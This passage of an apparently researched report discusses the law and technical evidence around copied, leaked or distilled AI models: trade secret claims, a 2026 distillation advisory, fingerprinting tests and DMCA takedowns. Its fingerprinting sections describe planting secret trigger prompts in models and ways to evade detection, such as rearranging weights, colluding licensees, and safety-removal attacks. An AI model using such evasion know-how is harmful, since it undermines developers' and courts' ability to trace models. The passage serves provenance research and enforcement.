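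Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who reuse a model without these documents may be acting outside its licence. That risk looks small for someone who downloads a model directly from its developer, since a developer that labelled its model "MIT" would have trouble suing people for believing the label. The risk is greater for Hospital C, which cannot tell whether the label on B's upload came from the developer or from B.

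### What publicity achieved in two cases

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming the model it had built on. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn intercepted the tool's traffic and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor soon confirmed that it had started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains how Cursor trained it further on code.

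Kimi K2.5's licence, like Kimi K2's, requires large commercial users to display the model's name, according to the text quoted in cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. Cursor was valued at $29.3 billion and probably exceeded the revenue threshold. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison, and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The clause may not have applied to Cursor, because that partnership may have had different terms.

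Moonshot got public credit without going to court, but the discovery depended on luck. VentureBeat reports that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and that Cursor quickly blocked it in Composer 2 as well. Customers use Composer 2 through Cursor's service, so an auditor had no model card on a hub to check.

The Japanese company Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March, calling it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Rakuten had developed it under a government-backed programme and released it under Apache 2.0. Black & White Path's *Japan's 'Self-Developed' 700B AI Model* reports that developers soon saw from its configuration file that the model reused DeepSeek V3. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reports that Rakuten had replaced DeepSeek's MIT licence file with its own Apache licence. After public criticism, Rakuten added a file that acknowledged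 DeepSeek's copyright.

DeepSeek had begun releasing V3 under the MIT licence a year earlier (SiliconANGLE, *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license*, 2025). Rakuten could therefore modify the model and sell the result, provided it kept DeepSeek's notice. If it had started from a model under the DeepSeek licence with the pass-on clause, it would also have had to repeat that licence's use restrictions.

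In both cases, critics wanted a well-known company to name its source, which embarrassed the company somewhat but did not reduce its revenue. Neither case tested whether publicity can make a company give up a profitable use that a licence forbids. Publicity would probably have even less effect on B, who has no public reputation to protect.

### Which repairs would help

Xu and colleagues simulated rules that a hub could apply to models with no recognisable licence. Under an inheritance rule, such a model takes the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under mandatory declaration, it must have a definite status, and the hub treats it as restricted if it has no terms to inherit. The table gives the average governance horizon, in steps, for different levels of enforcement.

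| Share of unlabelled models the hub reaches | Inheritance only | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 |

Inheritance alone does little until enforcement is almost complete, because many unlabelled models come from families in which no ancestor states any terms. Mandatory declaration also covers those families, but its advantage is modest at 50% enforcement, and the average of 19.8 at 75% comes from simulated results ranging from 8 to over 30. Part of the advantage comes from treating unlabelled models as restricted by default, which gives an auditor a clear answer even though a model's maker may have wanted no restrictions. A false declaration would also pass, since B could choose "MIT" from a menu.

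For longer lineages, Xu and colleagues want machine-readable records that do not depend on each uploader's model card. They suggest cryptographically signed statements of a model's origin, or a registry in which the hub itself carries restrictions from parent to child. A registry requires the hub to know each model's parent, and only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face declared one in the 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues. Many of the others may not have a parent, but if an uploader hides one, the hub would need a technical test to identify it.

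*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, considers what model cards should contain. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 85% had an explicit licence but only 21% had an acceptable use policy. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but their cards did not refer to it, and most listed the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

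Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card, which hubs could store in machine-readable form. It would list a model's parents and any other models whose outputs helped train it, along with the results of safety tests repeated after each significant modification. The proposal pairs the card with a standard use policy and a revised Apache licence that would make the policy binding. Anyone who distributed a derivative would have to include the licence and record their changes in the card.

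This would fix the mismatch in Qwen's documents, but developers who value the "open source" label would lose their claim to it under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which does not allow a licence to restrict fields of use. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may report selectively and that breaches are hard to detect. They suggest that hubs make people acknowledge the safety information before downloading, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Company A would probably fill in the card, so its own users would learn about the restrictions. But B could delete the card as easily as the licence, and Hospital C would still know nothing about the restrictions unless the hub recognised the model.

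## Legal claims over stolen, leaked or distilled models

Someone who steals the weights of a model its developer never released has no licence to break, so the developer's main claim is that the thief took a trade secret. AI companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits partly because other intellectual property rights protect them poorly, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

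Trade secret law avoids two of the obstacles to enforcing a model licence. A trade secret needs no human author, so it doesn't matter that training set the weights automatically. The Copyright Act overrides only state-law claims, so it doesn't block claims under the main American trade secret statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which is federal. But a trade secret claim depends on secrecy, which can be lost permanently once a file is copied.

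### What the developer has to prove

Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret, but its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which member states put into national law, has a very similar test.

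The weights of a hosted model fit both definitions well, since customers receive the model's answers but not the file. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026), an article by the litigation firm Beck Reed Riden, treats this as the easy part of the analysis.

Neither law lists the measures that count as reasonable. For weights, they would probably include limiting which staff can open the files, encrypting them, logging large transfers, and having employees and licensees sign confidentiality agreements. The measures need not be perfect, so a successful break-in does not by itself defeat the claim, but the developer has to prove that it took them. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes a Seventh Circuit ruling against a company that had not adequately shown that its customer lists and prices were secrets.

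A developer can keep its trade secret claim over a model's weights if it shares them with a cloud company under a duty of secrecy, but it loses that claim if it publishes them. The developer of an open-weight model may still have trade secrets in its training data or methods.

### A thief, a start-up and a hospital

Suppose the developer in the earlier example had kept its model on its own servers. One of the developer's engineers copies the weights and sells them to a start-up. Six months later the engineer also posts them online, and six months after that Hospital C downloads a copy.

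The engineer is clearly liable. American law forbids acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret through "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. The EU directive specifically covers unauthorised copying of electronic files.

The start-up's liability depends on what it knew or should have known. In the US, the developer must show that the start-up knew or had reason to know that the weights came from someone who had taken them improperly or owed a duty of secrecy. The EU test is whether it knew or "ought, under the circumstances, to have known" this. An engineer selling a leading model privately, without paperwork from its developer, should make most buyers suspicious. Under both laws, the recipient's knowledge matters when it uses the secret, not only when it first gets it. Even if the start-up honestly believed the sale was legitimate,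 a convincing letter from the developer could make its later use unlawful.

Trade secret theft can be hard to prove against a company even when there is good evidence against an individual. In August 2025, xAI sued a former researcher who it said had admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok models, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Hiring people who may have taken secrets was not enough to sustain the claim. xAI has appealed, arguing that the judge wrongly discounted supporting allegations about former employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse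 dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

Hospital C may have had no reason to suspect the file, especially if someone had renamed it. Its better defence is that the weights were no longer secret when it downloaded them.

### Once the file is public

No fixed number of downloads ends a trade secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court considered a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs that allegedly contained an industry trade secret. Hundreds of websites had posted the program by the time the industry sued, and the court refused to uphold a preliminary order against a man who had republished it. The court added that an obscure or brief posting does not necessarily destroy a secret. A developer that gets a leaked file taken down within an hour might therefore keep its claim against the few people who downloaded it, but after a year of open copying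 it almost certainly has no claim against new downloaders.

This holds even if C had read about the theft and knew what it was downloading. News of a theft gives recipients reason to know where a file came from, but this helps the developer only while the file is still hard to get.

The engineer remains liable after publishing the secret, and publication is itself a further act of misappropriation, probably the most expensive one. Under the directive, a defendant can have an injunction lifted once the information stops being secret, but only if the defendant was not responsible for the loss of secrecy. The start-up could use this rule if it had nothing to do with the posting, though it would still owe damages for its earlier use if it knew or should have known about the theft. Under most US states' trade secret statutes, a court can keep an injunction in force long enough to cancel the defendant's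 head start.

So as the model spreads, the developer has claims against fewer of the people who have it. This makes sense for a law that protects a commercial advantage, but someone worried about a dangerous model would want nearly the opposite.

### What a court can order

A court can order a defendant to stop using or disclosing the weights. The directive also lets courts order the destruction of electronic files that contain the secret, and impose recurring fines on anyone who disobeys. Courts can also act against "infringing goods" that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, for example by ordering their recall from the market. A model fine-tuned from stolen weights benefits from them, but it is less certain that a downloadable file counts as "goods".

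American courts can also order federal officers to seize property without warning its holder. The U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* reserves this for "extraordinary circumstances". The developer must show, among other things, that the holder would evade an ordinary order, actually possesses the secret, and would hide or destroy it if warned. It must also identify the location as far as is reasonable. A hearing normally follows within seven days. Seizure could work against the engineer if the only copy is on a drive at home. It is no use against an anonymous holder, and seizing one drive does not affect a copy that has already gone elsewhere.

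In the US, a developer can recover its own loss plus any further gain to the defendant, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. The sums could be very large for a leading model, but the engineer could not pay them, so a solvent start-up is a better target. The developer must sue within three years of when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it.

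European courts can treat an innocent recipient more leniently. Suppose Hospital C had bought the model from the start-up before the leak, with no reason for suspicion, and later received the developer's letter. If stopping would cause C disproportionate harm, and money would reasonably satisfy the developer, a court may let C keep using the model and pay no more than a licence would have cost. The directive's preamble rules this out where the use would break another law or probably harm consumers, so C might not be allowed to keep using a faulty medical model.

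Trade secret theft can also be a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) describes two federal offences. Ordinary theft carries up to 10 years in prison, and theft meant to benefit a foreign power carries up to 15. In 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The stolen files described Google's AI computing infrastructure, not a model's weights.

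US trade secret law applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if someone in the United States committed an act that furthered the offence. Copying weights from an American server would probably meet that test. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit applied the statute to a Chinese radio maker's worldwide sales because the company had promoted the products at American trade shows. But a US judgment has little effect on a company with no American assets unless a foreign court will enforce it, and prosecutors cannot try a suspect whose government refuses to extradite them.

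### Why computer misuse law stops at the break-in

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits entering a computer without authorisation, or using authorised access to get into parts of it that are closed to the user. An outsider who breaks into a developer's servers to take the weights violates it. Someone who later runs the file on their own machine has not entered anyone else's computer, so the statute does not apply to them unless they helped with the break-in. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also centres on unauthorised access.

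The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may not cover an engineer who copies a model's weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used his valid login to look up a number plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the statute, because he was entitled to open that database, whatever his reason. An engineer whose job includes opening the weights could make the same argument, so trade secret law is the better claim against insiders.

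### Whether distillation takes a secret

Distillation is harder to fit into these rules because the distiller has only the hosted model's answers, not the file. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When a competitor distils a developer's model, the developer has a weaker claim than it would over copied weights, because it chose to send out the answers and, as Henderson and Lemley argue, probably has no copyright in them.

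The competitor can also argue that it was reverse engineering, that is, buying a product and studying how it works. American law expressly treats this as proper. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, observed in early 2025 that experts had recently thought it practically impossible to reverse engineer a model like ChatGPT, but that doing so was now clearly possible, at least partly.

Developers answer that they sell access to a model so that they can keep the model itself. They argue that the secret is everything the model learned at great expense, and that a distiller extracts it through a service intended for something else. Beck Reed Riden thinks *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) could support them. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone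 could look up a single quote. It compared the bot's collection to aerial photography of a site that can't be seen from the ground.

The comparison is imperfect. Compulife's quotes came from a secret database, so collecting enough of them reproduced part of it. A language model's answers are not pieces of its weights, and the distilled model has different weights. A developer would have to persuade a court that abilities can be a secret even though any customer can observe them. Its argument would be stronger for the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, because it deliberately withholds that reasoning from customers.

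Most developers' terms of service forbid using outputs to build competing models, but nobody knows whether breaking such a term turns reverse engineering into improper means. The breach may matter more in Europe, where the directive allows people to study a product they lawfully possess only if no valid duty bars them from acquiring the secret. Under the directive's preamble, a contract can exclude reverse engineering, within limits set by other laws. In the US, opening accounts under false names looks like a stronger ground than breach of terms, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. The developer must still show that the false accounts were used to obtain a secret.

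The developer must also prove that the answers went into training. A defendant can say that it used them only to check its own model, which involves patterns of questions similar to those used in distillation. Musk made a similar point in court in 2026, when he called using other AIs for validation standard practice, but he also admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. His admission weakens any suggestion that only foreign rivals distill models, though it doesn't make distillation lawful.

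Courts had not settled the question by June 2026, according to a New York Times article quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. In a February 2025 lawsuit over a related issue, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, accused a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, of using specially written prompts to extract its secrets. It sued under the trade secret and computer misuse statutes and for breach of contract. Hrdy expected the trade secret claim to look very strong at first, but an attack designed to make a chatbot reveal hidden information is easier to call improper than a long series of ordinary questions.

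### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the news site MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' joint advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

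Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, citing about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. The allegations are detailed, but an advisory is not a court finding, and the labs making the allegations compete with the companies they accuse.

The six companies do not appear to have answered the advisory publicly, but China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

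*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no sanctions over distillation had followed by mid-October. Some people had expected the US to put the companies on its Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling them certain technology. Anthropic instead added technical defences, including one that stops users from editing conversation history, which limits their ability to extract the model's reasoning.

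Congress was already considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of distillers and a basis for sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection before the advisory came out. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), describes objections that the bill relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which companies write and can change at will. Critics wanted it to target deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to require a public summary of the evidence against each listed company. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that members of both parties proposed a separate bill in October for federal guidance on defending against distillation. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen,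 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

The technical defences seem to have had more effect so far than the law. An anonymous source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November could delay the model further by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

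Neither measure affects distilled models that are already available for download. A company that builds a product on one might now find it harder to claim it had no reason to suspect where the model's abilities came from, since three government agencies have named the model's developer. That would make the company liable only if a court decided that distillation can be misappropriation and the American lab could show that this particular model was trained on answers from the lab's own models.

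## Proving that a model is a copy

A developer that sues over a copied model has to show where the defendant's weights came from. The developer's licence covers only its own model and derivatives, and its trade secret claim fails if the start-up trained its model independently. Hospital C's file has a new name and no licence, because user B deleted the records that connected it to the developer.

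If B uploaded Company A's file unchanged, comparing the two files' checksums can prove it in seconds. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same checksum, and different files almost certainly do not. But even brief fine-tuning changes the checksum, so the developer also needs tests that can recognise an altered copy.

### What the claimant can inspect

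Anyone can download B's upload from the hub and compare its weights with the developer's. A company that sells hosted access to a model reveals only the model's answers. If Hospital C runs its copy on an internal network, outsiders can see neither the weights nor the answers.

During a lawsuit, a court can order the defendant to let an expert examine the weights. The claimant usually needs to present a plausible case first, and xAI's claim against OpenAI failed at this stage. Tests that need only a model's answers may therefore be most useful for getting access to its weights.

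### Secret prompts

Before releasing a model, a developer can train it to give a fixed answer to secret prompts. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), a pilot study, applied this technique to 11 language models. Each prompt contained the word "FINGERPRINT" and a jumble of characters from sources such as classical Chinese and Japanese Pokémon names. The models learned to reply with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training used at most 60 examples and took under a minute on one chip for a model with 13 billion weights. To test a suspect model, the developer sends it the prompts and counts how often it gives the planted answer. The test can be run on a model through a hosted service.

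A host can filter out such strange prompts. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore used natural English prompts in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), pairing each with a plausible answer that the model would rarely give. They planted 24,576 of these pairs in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss of performance.

A developer that supplies its weights to several licensees can find out whose copy leaked by planting different prompts in each copy. Licensees could defeat this by pooling their copies and refusing to answer any prompt on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore plant each prompt in a random selection of copies, so that some prompts are in all the colluders' copies. In their simulations with three colluders, they almost always identified at least one when they used more than 2,048 prompts in total.

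### The chance of a false match

Suppose the developer sends *k* secret prompts, and an unrelated model has probability *p* of giving the planted answer to each one. If the prompts are independent, the chance that the unrelated model gets all of them right is:

chance of a false match = *p*^*k*

With ten prompts and *p* = 0.1, that is one in ten billion. But fine-tuning may have erased some of the planted answers from a real copy, so the developer might accept six matches out of ten. The chance of at least *m* matches is the sum, for every *i* from *m* to *k*, of:

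C(*k*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *i*)

Here C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* prompts from *k*. For six or more matches out of ten, the sum is about 1 in 6,800.

The result also depends heavily on *p*. Nasery and colleagues found that, before they planted anything, their model gave the chosen answers an average probability of 0.014, so 0.1 seems cautious. But they picked each answer at random from only three candidates, so they can only rule out values of *p* above one third for every unrelated model. If *p* is one third, an unrelated model would match six or more of ten prompts about 8% of the time. Using more prompts solves this. With 1,024 prompts and a requirement that 77% match, the chance of a false match under their formula is far below one in a trillion, even if *p* is one third.

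All of these figures assume that one match does not make the next more likely. The ten prompts in *Instructional Fingerprinting* share a format and an answer, so a model that matches one is more likely to match the others. If one unrelated model in 1,000 had a quirk that made it reply "hedgehog" to any jumbled prompt of this kind, the chance of a false match would be at least 1 in 1,000, no matter how many such prompts the developer sent. The developer can check for such quirks by sending similar prompts that it never planted. An unrelated model could also match every prompt if someone had published the list and the model had been trained on it.

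Testing many models makes false matches more likely. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). If none of them were related to the developer's model, a test with a false match rate of 1 in 6,800 would flag more than 400, and a test with a 1% rate would flag 29,000. A developer that finds its suspect by scanning a hub should set a much stricter threshold or confirm the match with prompts that it did not use in the scan.

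### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can also hide a pattern, called a watermark, in the weights, for example by making small changes to a secret selection of them. To check a suspected copy, a tester needs its weights and the secret key to measure how much of the pattern remains. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that watermarking a model during training can require expensive retraining and make the model worse. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that watermarking also cannot help with models that are already public. Output watermarks instead mark the text a model produces, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) considers them insufficient to settle who owns a model.

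### Similarities that nobody planted

Other tests need no preparation, because they look for features that a copy inherits. The distance between two sets of weights is not a reliable test alone. *Instructional Fingerprinting* found that Llemma, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than the unrelated model Amber was (189 against 145 on the paper's scale).

The order of a model's hidden units, the small calculating elements in each layer, is more informative. The order is arbitrary, since rearranging the units would not change the model's answers, but ordinary fine-tuning leaves each unit in its place. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the two orders largely agree. If the models are unrelated, a unit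 is no more likely to pair with the unit in the same position than with any other.

The test turns this agreement into a p-value, the probability that independently trained models would agree at least as well by chance. The p-value is exact if the training method treats all units alike, as common methods do. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and got extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma, even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derived from Llama 2.

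Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared five tests that need access to a model's internals. They used LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 models that includes fine-tuned and merged versions, and set each test's false positive rate to 1%.

| Test | What it compares | Related models found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the model's gradients respond to small changes in the input | 37.4% |
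| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 63.4% |
| HuRef | The overall direction of the weights | 94.3% |
| PDF | The spread of the attention weights in each layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR | The numbers that represent each fragment of text | 100% |

Zhang and Goldstein designed MDIR, so its perfect score would be more convincing if someone else reproduced it. None of the models in the benchmark had been rearranged to hide their origin.

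A model's answers alone are weaker evidence that it is a copy. *SetPrint* (2026) describes a test that compares how misspellings change two models' answers. The test sends each model four prompts and 16 slightly misspelled versions of them, and collects ten answers to each. But *Stemma* (2026) notes that signals in a model's answers can shift when a host changes the prompts or settings around the model. Zhang and Goldstein also note that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

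Knowledge shared by two models is stronger evidence of copying when it is unusual. In 2024, critics tested Llama3-V with rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. It could read them, and so could MiniCPM, the model they suspected it of copying. The inscriptions worked much like secret prompts, although nobody had planted them to identify copies.

Tests that compare weights cannot detect distillation, which trains one model on another's answers without copying its weights. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from DeepSeek's own R1. *SELF* (2025) measured a distance of about 3.4 between the distilled model and the Qwen model, while unrelated models in its experiments were more than 34 apart. The test correctly identifies Qwen as the parent but does not reveal R1's role. The American labs that accuse Chinese companies of distillation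 would have to rely on other evidence, such as account records.

### What survives modification

Nasery and colleagues trained a model to give planted answers to secret prompts, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers. The model still gave the planted answer to 77% of the secret prompts when there were 1,024 of them, and to over 60% when there were 8,192. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived fine-tuning on general and medical data, and that they still worked after compression.

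*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal representation of refusing a request as a fingerprint. The fingerprint survived compression, fine-tuning and merging, but was vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. This is a serious weakness if the developer is looking for copies with the safeguards removed.

People merge models by combining their weights, often as a weighted average. Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate how much each model contributed from a small sample of the weights. For Monarch-7B, they estimated proportions of 37%, 35% and 29%, close to the 36%, 34% and 30% its maker had published. Their tool still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the merged models were so alike. A compressed copy was easier to identify. A version of Mistral 7B compressed to about four bits per weight scored 0.998 for similarity to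 the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

The tool named the right parent for each of 13 models with documented parents, and it wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. The true false positive rate could still be almost 3% (at 95% confidence), or higher, because many of the pairs share a model. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, although its makers had built it by expanding an existing model from 32 layers to 48, so a negative result does not prove that a model is original. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that tests designed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle images.

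Deliberate removal of a fingerprint is harder to measure. Someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, which defeats several of these tests. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first works out the rearrangement. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but it reliably separated related models from 141 unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust, and they do not claim to catch anyone who can afford large-scale retraining. B changed only the name and the documents, so the developer could probably identify B's upload, though it might not identify a copy held by a well-funded thief.

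### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), introduced the test listed as PDF in the table above. For each layer, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in four matrices used for attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. This gave four curves running from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 means the same shape. Most pairs among the 12 models the group compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

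Huawei's research lab denied training Pangu on top of another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei said some basic components drew on open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a company can run borrowed code with weights it trained itself.

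The statistics are open to challenge too. Twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.9. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, so 0.927 stands out less than the usual range suggests. A model has only a few dozen layers, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so two curves can more easily match by chance.

Two results support the accusers. Their test later did well on LeaFBench. They had also checked it on a Qwen model that Alibaba openly converted from an ordinary design to a mixture of experts, and the curves stayed similar. They accused Huawei of making the same kind of conversion. The correlation seems strong enough to justify an independent examination of both models, but not to settle the matter on its own.

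The parties to the dispute never had a shared procedure for such an examination. The Decoder reported that the analysis disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could rerun the calculations.

### What a court would want

Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal judges consider whether an expert's method has been tested, what its error rate is and whether other experts accept it. A developer in a civil case only has to show that copying is more likely than not, so it does not need odds of one in ten billion. Its expert must still be able to defend the method's error rate under cross-examination.

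The developer should choose the test and the threshold before it examines the suspected model. Otherwise it could try several tests and report only the one that matched, or find odd prompts that the model happens to answer in a fixed way and claim to have planted them. *Instructional Fingerprinting* acknowledges that preventing false claims may require a trusted third party. Before releasing its model, the developer could deposit the prompts and answers with such a party, or publish a checksum of the list, which would let others check later that the list had not changed without revealing its contents in advance.

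The expert should run the same test on known derivatives and on unrelated models of similar size and design, ideally without knowing which is which. The expert should also keep a copy of the suspect model's file, or a full record of its answers and settings, because the defendant can quickly replace a hosted model.

The developer needs to protect its secret prompts both before and after the test, because if they leak, a defendant can block them and a rival could train an innocent model to answer them. Nasery and colleagues advise treating a prompt as public once the developer has used it. A developer with 1,000 prompts could use 50 in its first investigation, give another batch to the court's expert and keep the rest in reserve.

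Even a convincing match doesn't prove that the defendant copied the developer's model. Two models can be similar because one came from the other or because both came from a third, so the developer also needs dated records to show which came first. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another's, wording that would suit an expert's report too. A match also doesn't show whether the defendant had permission.

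If the developer matches B's upload to its own model, it knows that the file is a copy but still does not know who B is. It also cannot test copies that people run privately. Identifying a copy does not disable it, so Hospital C's copy will keep working until someone persuades or orders the hospital to stop using it.

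## Removing copies from hubs and cloud services

A developer that has matched an upload to its own model may not know who uploaded it, but it knows which hub stores the file. The hub can delete the upload within hours, without a court order, and companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run the model. Neither step deletes copies that people have already downloaded.

### Copyright notices in the United States

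The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) shields a website from damages for its users' copyright infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about. The complaint, called a takedown notice, must identify the copyrighted work, give the location of the infringing copy, and include a signature and contact details. The sender must also state that it believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised, and declare under penalty of perjury that it is authorised to act for the owner.

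In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download Meta's leaked LLaMA model. The notice named the model and linked to the repository, but did not explain why copyright would cover a file of weights. Meta's agent added that, judging from a sample, most of other users' copies of the repository also infringed. GitHub then applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

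A hub has little reason to ask for that explanation. The DMCA generally protects it from the uploader's claims if it removes material in good faith, while leaving the material up exposes it to claims from the copyright owner. Doubt about whether anyone owns copyright in weights therefore rarely prevents a first removal. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can owe damages, but a developer can honestly believe it owns copyright in its weights when no court has rejected such a claim.

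The doubt matters more if the uploader sends a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the hub removed the material by mistake. To stay protected from liability to the uploader, the hub must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the developer reports that it has sued. The uploader can therefore force the developer either to let the copy return or to defend its copyright in court, which developers have so far avoided.

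Few anonymous uploaders are likely to file a counter-notice, because it must give their name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, point out that some people may stay silent for that reason. If the uploader stays silent, the upload stays down, and if they reply, the developer has someone to sue. The developer can also subpoena the hub for the uploader's identity, but the hub may have only an email address and some connection records.

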